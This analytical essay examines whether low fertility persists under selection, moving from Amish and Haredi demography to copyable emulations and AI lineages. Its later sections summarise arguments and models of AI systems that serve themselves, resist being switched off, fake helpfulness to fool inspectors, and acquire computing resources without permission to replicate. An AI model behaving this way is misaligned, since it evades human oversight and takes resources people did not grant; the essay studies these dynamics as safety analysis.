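It is hard to tell whether Amish growth is slowing. A commenter on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson's blog, calculated growth of 5.1 per cent a year for 1984 to 1992 and 3.2 per cent for 2008 to 2012. But even with seven children per woman and nobody leaving, the population could grow by only about 4.5 per cent a year, so the earlier figure is probably too high, and some of the apparent slowdown probably reflects better counting. Many Amish have also moved from farming into workshops and building trades as land has become expensive. Their families have stayed large so far, but the change is only a few decades old.

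The Hutterites are the best evidence on the other side. Their colonies grew from about 440 people in 1880 to 8,500 in 1950, or more than 4 per cent a year, and women who finished having children around the middle of the century had about ten each. Since then the Hutterites have kept most of their young people, their faith and their common property, but women married later and began to use birth control, and by the end of the century they were having roughly half as many children. The population still grows, but at less than 3 per cent a year. A group can therefore pass on nearly everything that sets it apart while its fertility falls by half. This is what Arenberg and colleagues mean when they say that high fertility is not a fixed trait.

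Haredi (ultra-Orthodox Jewish) women in Israel had about 7.5 children each in the early 2000s and about 6.5 some twenty years later. Part of the fall followed cuts in Israel's child allowances in 2003, which suggests that cost matters even to parents who regard having children as a religious duty. But Israel had about 1.4 million Haredim in 2024, about 14 per cent of its population, and their number was growing by about 4 per cent a year. If their fertility kept falling by half a child per decade, it would take about eighty years to reach 2.5, and by then the group would be several times its 2024 size.

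All three groups also depend on the societies around them. They buy medicine, sell goods and, in the Haredi case, receive public money from a majority that has small families. A group that made up half of a country would have to supply its own doctors, engineers and soldiers. Doctors and engineers need long schooling, and longer schooling has lowered fertility nearly everywhere else. We cannot tell from groups this small whether their way of life would survive if they became the majority.

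### A recovery that did not last

In December 2012, Jason Collins, one of the two researchers behind the 2019 projection, and Oliver Richards made a forecast that can now be checked, in a paper called *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population*. Fertility in developed countries had fallen from 2.81 children per woman in the early 1950s to 1.56 in the late 1990s, and had then risen to 1.66 by 2005–10. Collins and Richards expected it to keep rising past replacement. They argued that immigration could not explain the increase so far, since fertility had also risen in countries with few immigrants, such as Japan.

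Their model made the idea plausible. In it, a shock such as the contraceptive pill cuts the fertility of most people, but not that of a minority whose genes make them immune. In one version, fertility starts at 3.6 children per woman and falls to 1.8. If 40 per cent of people are immune, fertility is above replacement again in the next generation. If only 1 per cent are, the recovery takes seven generations when the gene for large families is dominant and nineteen when it is recessive. The forecast therefore depended on the share of people who were immune, which was unknown.

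The recovery in fertility then reversed. Japan's fertility rose from 1.26 births per woman in 2005 to 1.45 in 2015 and fell to 1.15 by 2024. In the United States it dropped from 2.12 in 2007 to about 1.6 in 2024. Europe as a whole is now at 1.4, lower than when the recovery began.

The original rise of 0.10 children in ten years was exactly what the later projection would have predicted. At that pace, fertility in developed countries would now be about 1.8. But the rise could easily have had another cause. The most likely alternative is that women's long postponement of births had begun to slow.

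The failure counts against the claim that selection was already strong enough to show in national figures. It counts less against selection as such, because the UN's 2011 projections, which took no account of inheritance, were also too high. They projected that fertility in developed countries would reach 1.97 children per woman by the middle of the century.

### Rome as a test

Hanson doubts an early recovery partly because selection did not visibly reverse the long decline of the Greek and Roman empires. Lionel Page, who wrote the 2019 paper with Collins, called this a fair question in a reply to Hanson's post.

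Another commenter on the same Overcoming Bias post questioned whether the decline had happened. He quoted a study of Roman demography suggesting that the empire's population was nearly constant and that most people did not limit births. Only the elite seem to have kept their families small, largely by abandoning infants, to avoid dividing their estates among many heirs. If so, the empire had no general fall in fertility for selection to reverse.

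The Roman elite may be a better test than the empire as a whole. Elite families had few heirs for generations, and the elite did not become a class of large families. But newcomers kept replacing the families that died out, and an heir to a great estate had the same reason to limit births as his father. Rome therefore shows that an incentive can keep fertility low in one class for a long time, though it is weak evidence about a whole population.

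### What would count as evidence in the coming decades

The strict religious groups should provide the earliest evidence on whether low fertility will last, because they change fastest. At present rates, the Amish would number about 950,000 in 2050 and Israel's Haredim nearly 4 million. If these much larger groups still averaged five or more children per woman and kept four fifths of them, it would be hard to maintain that modern life eventually lowers fertility in every group. If they followed the Hutterites and their fertility kept falling towards 2.5, or if many more of their children left as they took up ordinary jobs, the case for lasting low fertility would be much stronger.

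In national figures, the number of children women have over their lifetimes is a better guide than the yearly rate that misled Collins and Richards. Women born around 1990 will have finished having children by about 2035. If selection is raising fertility, lifetime fertility should increase from one generation to the next in countries that completed the transition early, because people with many siblings make up a growing share of the population. If it rose equally among people of every background, a change in policy or custom would be the better explanation. If it kept falling among people from large families, that would show that cultural change was still lowering fertility faster than selection was raising it.

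Researchers can use DNA to check whether the genetic variants associated with large families among people born in the 1940s are still associated with them among people born in the 1990s. If they are, selection can keep favoring the same variants, which should become measurably more common. If different variants are associated with large families in each generation, the genetic argument becomes much weaker, and the prediction of a Malthusian return would rest on groups that pass on their way of life through upbringing.

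Low national fertility averages in 2060 would be strong evidence against Collins and Page, who project that European fertility will be well above two children per woman by the end of the century, but little evidence against Darwin's argument, because he allowed thousands of years.

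## What changes when agents can be copied

Charles Galton Darwin thought selection might take thousands of years to bring back large families, because human generations are long and children resemble their parents only loosely. Neither limit applies to software agents that can copy themselves, so people who predict a Malthusian return think such agents would bring it about quickly. Those who expect restraint in reproduction to last can answer that copying preserves it as exactly as any other trait.

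Most of the literature is about emulations of human brains, because economists can assume that an emulation would have the skills and desires of the person it came from. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, so the arguments rest on economic theory and on how easy it is to copy software.

Children mature slowly and are expensive to raise, most people want only a few, and many children do not share their parents' inclination to have large families. Copying weakens each of these limits on human population growth in a different way.

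### Slow maturation

A human population growing at Malthus's 2.8 per cent a year takes twenty-five years to double. Bostrom thinks a population of emulations could double in days or less, since copying is almost instant and each copy starts as an adult.

Suppose, more cautiously, that the number of copies doubles every month while output grows by 30 per cent a year, about ten times as fast as the world economy grows now. After a year there are 2¹² = 4,096 times as many copies and 1.3 times as much output, so output per copy has fallen to about 1/3,150 of its original level.

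No state could sustain a guaranteed income under growth like this. If a state began by spending 1 per cent of output on fixed stipends for digital minds, the cost would exceed total output in the seventh month. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) points out that an equal stipend for everyone would have to fall below what a human needs to live, since a digital mind could probably live on much less. To avoid this, a state would have to favour humans over minds with an equal claim, or limit how fast digital minds reproduce. Shulman and Bostrom think people would accept such limits on their own reproduction if they could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor. Would-be parents might have to post a bond large enough to support each child, or the state might issue permits by quota.

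According to *Superintelligence 17*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argues that a common pool of resources open to every newcomer leads to population growth until the resources run out, and that the remedy is to make parents pay for their offspring. Garrett Hardin's similar warning about welfare states has not come true, but human parents can have only about one child a year, and few want that many. Making parents pay would protect public money but would not stop agents from copying themselves, because a copy can earn its own living.

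### Where copying stops

In practice, the monthly doubling in the example could not last a year, because every copy needs hardware, electricity and cooling. Once a new copy would earn no more than these inputs cost, nobody gains by making it.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 emulated lawyers each earn $8,000 a month and cost $1,000 a month to run. Their number doubles every month, and their wage halves each time their number quadruples.

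| Month | Lawyers | Monthly wage | Left after running cost, each | Left after running cost, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $7.0 million |
| 1 | 2,000 | $5,657 | $4,657 | $9.3 million |
| 2 | 4,000 | $4,000 | $3,000 | $12.0 million |
| 3 | 8,000 | $2,828 | $1,828 | $14.6 million |
| 4 | 16,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $16.0 million |
| 5 | 32,000 | $1,414 | $414 | $13.3 million |
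| 6 | 64,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $0 |

Copying stops after six months. By then the wage has fallen to an eighth of its original level, a far smaller drop than the first calculation implied, and the trade earns eight times as much as before. But each lawyer earns only its subsistence income, the cost of keeping one copy running, so the trade has returned to Malthusian conditions.

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects employers in almost every trade to train one emulation for a job and copy it as many times as they like. He also expects emulations to displace humans in most jobs.

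The first calculation also wrongly treated output as independent of the number of copies. Copies are workers, so adding them raises output. Today, factories can add machines faster than the workforce grows, so each extra machine adds less to output. Hanson's *Brain emulation economies* (2015) argues that this limit would disappear if factories could also make the hardware that workers run on. In *The Age of Em*, he suggests that the world economy might then double every few weeks.

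Growth that fast would not keep income per head high or rising, because the population of emulations could grow as fast as factories could build computers. Rapid progress might hold income a little above subsistence, as steady progress did in the hypothetical village with the plough.

The cost of running a copy would not stay fixed either. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects people to keep making copies until they have bid the price of computing up to meet the falling wage, so part of the gain would go to hardware owners. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, finds similarly for artificial intelligence in general that wages settle at the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and that labour's share of national income falls towards zero. Those wages could be well above the price of electricity if the computing power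 has other valuable uses. Shulman and Bostrom expect that as natural resources become scarce, wages will fall towards the subsistence level of machines, which might be too low for humans to live on.

The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in *Superintelligence 17*, thinks instead that smart machines will always complement some human workers. For example, patients who grow rich from working with machines might pay a doctor well to be their coach, persuader and friend. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, accepts this for an early period, when machines do only a few jobs and make the remaining human work more valuable, but argues that wages fall once machines can do most jobs. An emulated doctor could also coach and befriend patients, so Cowen's argument depends on customers who insist on a human. Such customers would help some human workers but would not raise the wages of copies.

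### The cost of raising a child

In Hillard Kaplan's theory, expensive schooling limits family size, but it would not limit copying, because a copy of a trained lawyer is already trained. In Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson divides the wage for a type of job into the cost of the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the work. If training a lawyer costs $320,000, spreading that over 64,000 copies brings it to $5 each.

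If agents can be copied, a lineage could spend heavily on training one member and still make as many copies of it as it could afford to run, so more education would no longer mean fewer successors.

Emulations might still want children in the ordinary sense. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, suspects the desire for children is the hardest human desire to change. But early emulation technology probably could not create a baby's brain, and even if it could, a child would be a poor investment compared with an adult copy. Selection would then favour emulations who spent their money on copies instead.

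### Weak desire for descendants

Hanson's argument does not require anyone to want copies for their own sake. He imagines an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start without her possessions, job or spouse. She would plausibly agree if she thought the copy would find its life worth living.

The copy does not need any money at first. If wages are high enough, it can borrow the price of its hardware, repay the loan from its earnings and still be glad to exist. The lawyer can therefore keep agreeing to be copied until wages fall to the lowest income she thinks worth living on. If most emulations refuse such offers and a few accept, those few set the wage for everyone in the trade. By "a few", Hanson means enough that they cannot conspire to keep wages up. Many of the other lawyers lose their jobs, and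 a large share of those still working may be copies of one person.

A very small minority of agents could quickly become the majority. The human group in the earlier example, growing by 3 per cent a year, needed about 234 years to equal everyone else in number. Starting from the same share, agents that doubled every month would need ten months, if they could get the hardware.

Emulations' own desires could still limit the number of copies if every capable emulation refused to work below some comfortable wage. Hanson expects selection to remove this limit. As wages fall, only emulations who value life even when it is hard keep making copies, and soon most of the population descends from them. Investors would speed this up, because emulations willing to work hard for little are the most likely to repay their loans.

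Hanson expects selection to favour whoever earns the highest long-run return on everything, including training and rest, rather than those keenest to copy themselves. An emulation that copied itself wildly just because it liked having copies would leave many descendants at first but waste money that could have bought more later. The agents he expects to win would give up luxuries that did not make them more productive, but they would not make themselves as poor as possible. Their disposition to grow may look like restraint for a while.

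The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Econlib (2016) that if employers copy only a tiny, hand-picked group, they will choose humble workaholics with hardly any personal life, not the emulations with recognisably human lives that Hanson describes. This is a fair criticism of the book's detail, but it does not weaken the prediction about wages, since such workers would accept lower pay than most people.

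Hanson also argued in 1994 that low incomes would not be bad from the point of view of emulations with many copies. By making the copies, they had shown that they preferred many poorer copies to one richer one, as parents do when they give up leisure to have children. Hal Finney disputed this in a mailing-list message, *Re: Upload Economics* (2000), arguing that every emulation might prefer a thousand copies earning a million dollars each to a million copies earning a thousand dollars each, and yet each might gain by making one more copy.

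The table supports Finney's argument. With 32,000 lawyers, one more copy earns $1,414 and costs $1,000 to run, so whoever makes it gains $414, but the extra competition reduces the other lawyers' combined income by about $707. The lawyers as a group would do best to stop at 16,000. If they copy independently, they continue until there are 64,000 and have nothing left after running costs. Malthusian conditions can therefore return even if nobody wants them or has a strong desire for descendants.

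### Inheritance without losses

About 15 per cent of Amish children leave the community, a transmission rate of about 85 per cent, so the Amish grow only because their families are so large. Copying removes most of this loss. Bostrom thinks emulations could avoid mutation by checking several times that a copy is identical to its original before running it. At a transmission rate of 99.9 per cent, a type needs only 1.001 successors per agent to grow. A human group with 1.01 successors per agent would shrink if it lost children at the Amish rate, but a copied type with 1.01 successors per agent each month would double in about six and a half years.

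A copied emulation also inherits more than a child does, including its original's education, habits, beliefs and loyalties, however the original acquired them. The best reason to doubt an early return to population growth is that human children resemble their parents only weakly, and that reason would not apply to copies.

Selection would also keep up with changing circumstances far more easily, because many more generations would pass before they changed. A hundred human generations take nearly three thousand years, while a hundred monthly doublings would take a little over eight years. Hanson concludes that selection would catch up with social change and again become a powerful influence on what people value. Shulman and Bostrom add that owners could delete an outdated mind and immediately replace it with a fully trained new one, so the population's make-up might change even faster.

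### Restraint that copies itself

Exact copying preserves a disposition to limit reproduction just as well as a disposition to expand. If every original limited its own copying, every copy would too, and selection would have no variation to act on, however fast the agents could copy themselves. Human populations cannot preserve restraint this way, because some children of restrained parents want large families.

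Copies might also drift from their original's values as they lived different lives. Shulman suggests that they could agree in advance to let a fresh copy from the same saved state replace them after a short time, so that their lineage could keep the same aims indefinitely. He calls such a lineage a superorganism if its members are willing to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. He thinks competition would favour superorganisms because they could experiment on themselves, delete the failures and keep the improvements.

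Such a lineage could also solve Finney's problem. An improved emulation that copied itself as much as it could would soon drive its own wages down to subsistence. A lineage that shared one set of stable aims could instead limit its copying and keep the profit. In the table, it would stop at 16,000 lawyers and have $16 million a month left over. Some lineages might manage this even without identical values. Hanson expected some families of copies to decide centrally how many copies to make, so that they could charge enough to recover the cost of training.

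The lineage shows restraint only in a narrow sense, since it limits its numbers in one trade to earn more. Shulman expects it to spend the profit on further experiments or other projects, which could include making copies for other trades. The strategy also works only while no rival can supply equally good lawyers. The example is therefore evidence that copyable agents can coordinate to limit their numbers, but not that they would leave resources unused.

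Hanson replied to Shulman in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs* that copies doing different tasks learn different things, and that there may be no easy way to merge what they learn into one mind. A lineage that keeps resetting its members to the same saved state therefore gives up much of its capacity to improve. Keeping values identical while skills diverge would also be difficult, because in a large mind the values may not be separable from everything else. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would handle most coordination more efficiently.

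Much depends on whether restraint can be separated from an agent's other values. To limit its numbers, a lineage needs only one shared rule that survives while its members learn new trades and meet new people. If engineers could fix that rule and leave the rest of the mind free to develop, the disadvantages Hanson describes would be small. Otherwise, restraint would hold a lineage back, and lineages that gave it up would outgrow those that kept it.

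Bostrom objects that not all the originals would show restraint. He thinks it safe to assume that some people alive now would upload themselves if they could, make many copies and happily give up leisure to make more. These uploads would eventually dominate the population, even if copying were perfect, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them.

The strength of this objection depends on how many people become originals and who chooses them. If one volunteer in a hundred were eager to be copied, thirty volunteers picked at random would include no such person about three times out of four, while a thousand would almost certainly include several. Hanson thinks that billions of copies of the first few dozen emulations might fill almost all jobs, so the originals could be few enough to choose with care. But the choice would not be random, because people eager to be copied would volunteer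 first and investors would prefer them. Initial variety could be avoided only if somebody who valued restraint controlled who became an emulation.

Bostrom adds that even a uniform population would not stay uniform. Emulations would grow up, pick up new ideas and acquire new mental abilities, and some might exchange parts of their minds with others. Any of these changes could turn an agent that limits its copying into one that copies itself eagerly, and checking each copy against the original when it is made would not prevent this. He thinks only a completely static society that banned personal experiment and social reform could rule out such changes, and he would not want to live in one.

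He suggests a partial remedy, which he calls a safety pact. Before changing itself, an agent could give another agent it trusts, perhaps a copy of itself, the power to reverse the change if the original agent would not have approved of it beforehand. Agents that are keen to copy themselves could use the same pacts to stay that way, so the pacts would stabilise whatever values agents started with.

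Changes in disposition threaten restraint more than expansion. A lineage that doubles every month can lose a tenth of its members to restraint each time and still grow by 80 per cent. By contrast, if one agent in a restrained population of a billion began to double monthly and nobody stopped it, its copies would outnumber the rest after thirty months. Exact copying makes restraint much more durable than it is among people, but the copying has to work almost without exception, or somebody has to enforce restraint.

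### When the owner decides

In the cases so far, the agent itself, or a lender with its consent, decides whether to copy the agent. If a company owned its digital workers, the company would decide. The workers' own disposition to multiply would then matter very little, just as dairy cattle are numerous because farmers sell milk, not because cows want calves.

An owner would want another copy whenever it earned more than it cost to run, so the lawyers in the table would reach the same numbers even if they were indifferent to having copies or opposed to it. A single owner of all the lawyers would stop at 16,000 and keep the $16 million a month, while competing owners would go on to 64,000. An owner who held back on principle would leave the work to others. The copies would therefore multiply even if they and their human owners had little desire for descendants.

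A Malthusian return of this kind need not make everyone poor. After a conversation with Hanson, Caplan wrote in Econlib that they agreed humans would go on consuming far more than subsistence, while the much more numerous intelligent machines would earn only enough to keep running. Human fertility could stay low throughout, and life for the machines' owners would look much like a continuation of the demographic transition.

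In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, a 2018 set of conference slides, the economist Anton Korinek models humans and machines by the same rules. Both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply, supply labour, and need resources in fixed supply, such as land and energy. If labour receives two thirds of output, humans gain from having machines once a machine produces more than 1.5 times as much as a human per unit of upkeep.

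In the outcome that is best for humans, each machine uses only what it needs to subsist, and humans receive their own wages and all the income from land. Korinek says this could mean either that humans own everything, including the machines, or that the machines are "emancipated but broke". Legal freedom would not raise a copy's income if it owned no land or capital and had to compete with other copies for work. If the machines own some of the scarce resources, their share goes into more machines, and there are fewer humans.

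Korinek also asks what happens if machines keep becoming more productive. Human wages and numbers then shrink towards zero unless at least one of three conditions holds:

- humans keep all the scarce resources, so that machines have no property of their own
- the resources that humans need are of no use to machines
- machines cannot do without something that only human labour can produce

The second and third conditions are hard to rely on, since both humans and machines need energy and space, and an emulation could do almost any human job. That leaves ownership, but Korinek's model assumes that property rights hold and gives no reason why machines that did nearly all the work would keep respecting them.

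Ownership may also fail without revolt or theft. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which firms own machines that make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software sets how much of each it makes, and the new machines run the same software. In an efficient economy, each machine makes one replacement and the rest of its output goes to people. Occasionally a small error produces a machine that makes slightly more machines and slightly fewer goods.

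If buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs, they pay less for the faulty type. Firms then give that type less electricity, so it reproduces slowly and dies out. Replication then follows the owners' interests.

The result changes if buyers judge a machine only by imperfect signs of its performance. A small error gives the machine a small advantage in reproduction, but it is also hard to detect, and the market penalty shrinks much faster than the advantage does. For example, an error of one part in a hundred might bring an advantage of about one in a hundred and a penalty of about one in ten thousand. The faulty machines spread, then machines with slightly worse errors spread among them, and the process repeats. Unless the signs are perfect, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. This happens even though the owners never chose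 to have more machines and the machines need not want anything, because the tendency to grow that matters in this economy is in the software.

The mathematics describes where competitive markets end up but not how long they take to get there. The model has no government, and no one in it scraps a whole type of machine after noticing that consumer goods are disappearing. Real owners could also keep a verified master copy and make every new machine from it, instead of letting each generation of machines produce the next. Exact copying would then preserve the owners' choice, just as it preserves a lineage's restraint, as long as the owners checked the copies and agreed on what the master copy should do.

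## Whether selection among AI systems favours growth or restraint

Companies already run many copies of their AI systems, so selection can act on existing software as well as on the emulations economists imagine. Because people decide how many copies exist, whether selection favours systems that multiply or hold back depends first on what those people want, and later on how much influence the systems gain over that decision.

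### How AI systems replicate now

A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights, which a developer sets by training. The developer can load the same weights onto as many computers as it can pay for, and each running copy does separate work. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) mentions that OpenAI ran about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematical problem in September 2026.

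Running more copies spreads a model without changing it. Developers make changes when they train a successor, usually reusing the design, data and methods that worked last time. They also use distillation, which means training a new model to imitate an existing model's answers. Lo and Zhao treat models that share such a recipe as one lineage, and each round of training and release as a generation. A round takes three months to a year, so one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations.

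People make the selection decisions at every step. Companies choose which model to build on, customers choose which one to pay for, and copies stop running when nobody pays for the computing. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) covers a later stage, in which AI programs design their own successors, but still assumes that humans will at first decide which programs receive computing power.

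Unlike parents, who decide whether to have a child, a model does not control whether anyone copies it. Its successor may also combine a design from one company with methods from another. The number of copies therefore reveals little about the model's disposition to grow, as with the emulated lawyers, whose owners chose how many to run.

### The argument from competition

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) gives the best-known argument that competition will favour AI systems that serve themselves. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it when ChatGPT was a few months old and AI agents could do very little. He started from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, which match the premises about variation, inheritance and differences in growth in the argument for a Malthusian return.

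Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet all three conditions, because companies will adapt agents to different jobs, each version will borrow from earlier ones, and customers will adopt some versions more widely than others. AI systems do not have to reproduce in the ordinary sense for their traits to spread. Much of Chrome's design spread without reproduction when Microsoft replaced Internet Explorer, a rival browser, with one that uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

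His conclusion concerned how AI systems would behave more than how many there would be. He expected the most successful systems to be selfish, meaning that they would behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intended to. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and another tells its agents not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options. They will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy them. Similarly, if two systems are equally useful, the one that is harder to switch off will stay in use longer.

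Hendrycks cited the history of AI as evidence. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, from the 2010s, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger, but nobody could read its reasoning in the same way. This shows that competition can lead developers to give up some understanding and control for better performance. It is weaker evidence that the systems become selfish, since AlphaZero did nothing to spread itself.

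Hendrycks considered whether AI systems might cooperate with humans for the same reasons that many animals cooperate. He thought they would return favours only while humans had something to offer them, and that favouring relatives would make them loyal to one another rather than to humans. Moral reasoning would protect humans only if moral truths exist, reason can discover them, those truths are good for humans, and the systems act on them. He did not think anyone should stake the future on all of these conditions being true.

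### Breeding and wild selection

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* that a population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still evolve quite differently from wild animals. Human engineers can partly foresee what a change will do, so they can make large changes on purpose, whereas natural evolution proceeds through many small, accidental ones. Engineers also copy improvements from competitors, which tangles the lines of descent, so no single lineage keeps its advantages long enough to be selected in the usual way.

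Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better comparison for selection among AI systems than evolution in the wild. Breeders can select dogs for gentleness. Similarly, if customers want obedient AI systems, fierce competition between companies could favour obedience. However, they agree with Hendrycks that highly intelligent systems reproducing without human supervision would be a grave danger to human societies.

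Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, call these two cases the breeder scenario, in which humans control reproduction, and the ecosystem scenario, in which selection comes from an open environment. They worry about both. Müller and colleagues' *Reply to Boudry* (2026) argues that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, and that such tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing anything about genes. He adds that deception evolved in animals because it helped the deceiver's genes to spread, whereas a released model's spread does not depend on how well it deceives anyone.

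Hendrycks noted that an AI system can win customers by merely seeming useful, for example by telling people what they want to hear. This habit could spread over several generations of models even if no single copy gained anything from it, because developers build each new model partly from what pleased the users of the last one.

Domestication also does not determine how many AI systems there will be. Boudry and Friederich mention that humans and their livestock make up more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals. Even if domesticated AI systems were never selfish, they could, like dairy cattle, become very numerous because their owners profit from them.

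### When helping people pays

Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favour AI systems that spend resources on people instead of on making more copies of themselves. They start from the novelist Samuel Butler's suggestion in 1863 that machines would treat humans kindly because the machines would depend on them. Their model shows that dependence alone is not enough for selection to favour such systems.

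In the model, each copy either uses everything it earns to make further copies or gives up part of its earnings to provide a service to people, such as maintaining infrastructure. The second behaviour, which Lo and Zhao call aligned, is a form of restraint because it slows the lineage's growth. Each copy chooses separately, but an inherited tendency sets what share of the lineage's copies help.

Copies of one model share weights, hardware and suppliers, so they can all fail together. People then restore some of the copies, preferring those that helped. Suppose such failures occur in one in fifty cycles of training and release, helping reduces a copy's growth by a tenth, and a copy that does not help leaves 1.1 copies in a normal cycle. Suppose also that people restore every copy that helped and no others. Starting from 1,000 copies, lineages with different tendencies would fare as follows.

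| Share of copies that help | Copies after 49 normal cycles | Copies after a failure in the 50th |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 106,700 | 0 |
| 5% | 83,500 | 4,200 |
| 20% | 39,700 | 7,900 |
| 50% | 8,600 | 4,300 |
| 100% | 610 | 610 |

The lineage that never helps is the largest until the failure wipes it out. The lineage that always helps loses nothing in the failure, but it shrinks throughout the period before it. A lineage in which a fifth of the copies help does best over the whole period. Helping slows growth but protects against failures, so the best amount depends on how often failures happen and how much growth is lost.

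Lo and Zhao derive a formula for the best share when people do nothing for the copies except restore them:

best share = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/(2*s* − 1) − (1 − *p*)*a*/(2*s* − 1)

Here *p* is the chance of a failure in any cycle, and *c* is the fraction of its growth that a copy gives up by helping. The probability that people restore a copy is *s* if it helped and 1 − *s*, by mistake, if it did not. The quantity *a* is the lineage's ability to restore its own copies, as a fraction of humans' ability to restore them. If the formula gives a negative number, selection favours no helping at all.

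With the figures in the table, *p*/*c* is 0.02 ÷ 0.10, or 20 per cent. The other two terms can only lower the result, and each sets a threshold beyond which there is no helping.

**Accuracy of human targeting.** If people are right about which copies to restore 95 per cent of the time, the best share to devote to helping them falls from 20 to about 15 per cent, because some copies get restored without having helped. Below about 86 per cent accuracy the best share is zero, even if the lineage cannot restore itself at all. If people restored copies at random, helping would give a lineage no advantage, however much it depended on them. A lineage that helps may leave people richer and better able to repair everything, but its rivals benefit equally.

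Even if people never make a mistake, helping disappears once the lineage can restore about a fifth as many copies as humans can. This threshold is low because failures are rare. Suppose a failure happens in one cycle out of fifty, and the lineage can save 20 copies in every hundred by itself. If one copy in a hundred starts to help, 21 copies survive the failure instead of 20, a gain of 5 per cent. In each of the other 49 cycles the lineage grows by 0.1 per cent less, and these losses add up to almost 5 per cent.

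People could also reward helpful copies in normal times, for instance with more computing power. If the reward made up for what copies lost by helping, selection would favour lineages in which every copy helped. Payment for useful work is the closest current equivalent, and it probably does more to make today's systems helpful than any prospect of repair.

In Lo and Zhao's model, restraint helps a lineage grow faster in the long run. The small Swedish families' restraint instead left them with fewer descendants, and a lineage that held back as they did would shrink relative to others in the model too.

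The insurance also works only if copies choose separately. If every copy in a lineage always made the same choice, the lineage could not spread its risk, and selection would favour a pure strategy over a mixture. Lo and Zhao think separate choice is most plausible for copies deployed independently.

### Why the advantage can fade

A lineage could use its resources to learn to repair itself instead of to help people. Selection then favours whichever use restores more copies with the same resources. As soon as self-repair restores more, the best share of copies to have helping people drops straight to zero.

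Growth in numbers can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose humans can restore a fixed number of copies after a failure, and the lineage can restore one in a hundred by itself. With the figures above, helping is no longer an advantage once there are about twenty times as many copies as humans could restore, because each copy's share of human help is then too small. If the lineage can keep growing without human help, helping eventually disappears permanently.

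People may also stop checking which copies help. Checking takes effort, and people who do not check still get most of the benefits. Lo and Zhao model careful and careless people as two inherited types and find that the careful type dies out if everyone shares the benefits equally. Careful people can survive if they get some extra benefit, but only if there are enough of them at the start. This part of the model is the least convincing, because a government or an insurer could hire inspectors and spread the cost. Lo and Zhao accept that real human responses depend on more complex institutions.

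Direct human control avoids some of these problems while it lasts, because people can refuse to copy systems they judge to be serving themselves. In Lo and Zhao's example, inspectors misjudge a tenth of copies, and helping reduces a copy's growth by 10 per cent while faking help reduces it by 15 per cent. A penalty that removes less than about 12 per cent of a copy's successors is too weak, because copies that serve themselves still outgrow those that help. A penalty above about 56 per cent favours copies that only appear to help, because inspectors penalise some honest copies by mistake but miss skilful fakes.

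If control ends and people no longer treat helpful copies differently, helpful copies can decline quickly. Where helping reduces a copy's reproduction by 5 per cent per generation and failures are rare, the ratio of helpful copies to others falls by more than nine tenths in fifty AI generations, roughly one human generation. Where people still somewhat favour helpful copies, selection acts more slowly. In three simulated cases, the population typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations to settle near its long-run mixture. AI systems could therefore behave well for a long time after control ended, while selection slowly made them less helpful.

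Selection may also preserve too little helping to sustain the human population. Lo and Zhao add a simple equation in which helpful copies raise human population growth and the others lower it, and both effects grow with the number of copies. In 1,000 runs of one version from the same starting point, humans came out ahead in 52 per cent. The outcome depended on when failures happened to occur, because early failures slowed the growth of AI and gave the human population time to expand. If the lineages cannot restore themselves at all, they cannot drive humans to extinction, because a shrinking human population leaves more and more failed copies unrepaired.

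Nobody has measured how often whole lineages fail, how much they lose by helping, or how accurately people can target their help. Lo and Zhao call their thresholds "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts". The model is mainly useful for showing what must hold for a claim like Butler's to be true.

### A population that grows only above a critical size

Lo and Zhao's lineages can begin at any size, but in *Ecology of AI Agents* (October 2026), Crawley and Tanaka study a population that grows only if it starts out large enough. Its agents pursue goals their developers did not intend and try to acquire computing resources without permission so that they can run more agents. The population gains members when these attempts succeed and loses them when people shut agents down or the agents run out of resources.

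If each agent works alone, the size of the population makes no difference. Twice as many agents produce twice as many additions and twice as many losses, so the population grows only if each agent is capable enough. If the agents work together, a larger group is more likely to succeed, and then

growth rate per agent ∝ *k* × *P*(*N*) − *m*

where *P*(*N*) is the chance that a group of *N* agents succeeds, *k* is the number of agents added per existing agent after a success, and *m* is the fraction lost in the same period. A small group dwindles because its successes do not make up for its losses. A group of the same agents above the critical size grows.

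In an Allee effect, each additional member of a population makes life easier for the rest, the reverse of the Malthusian mechanism. Ecologists named the effect after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish in a group survived longer than a goldfish alone.

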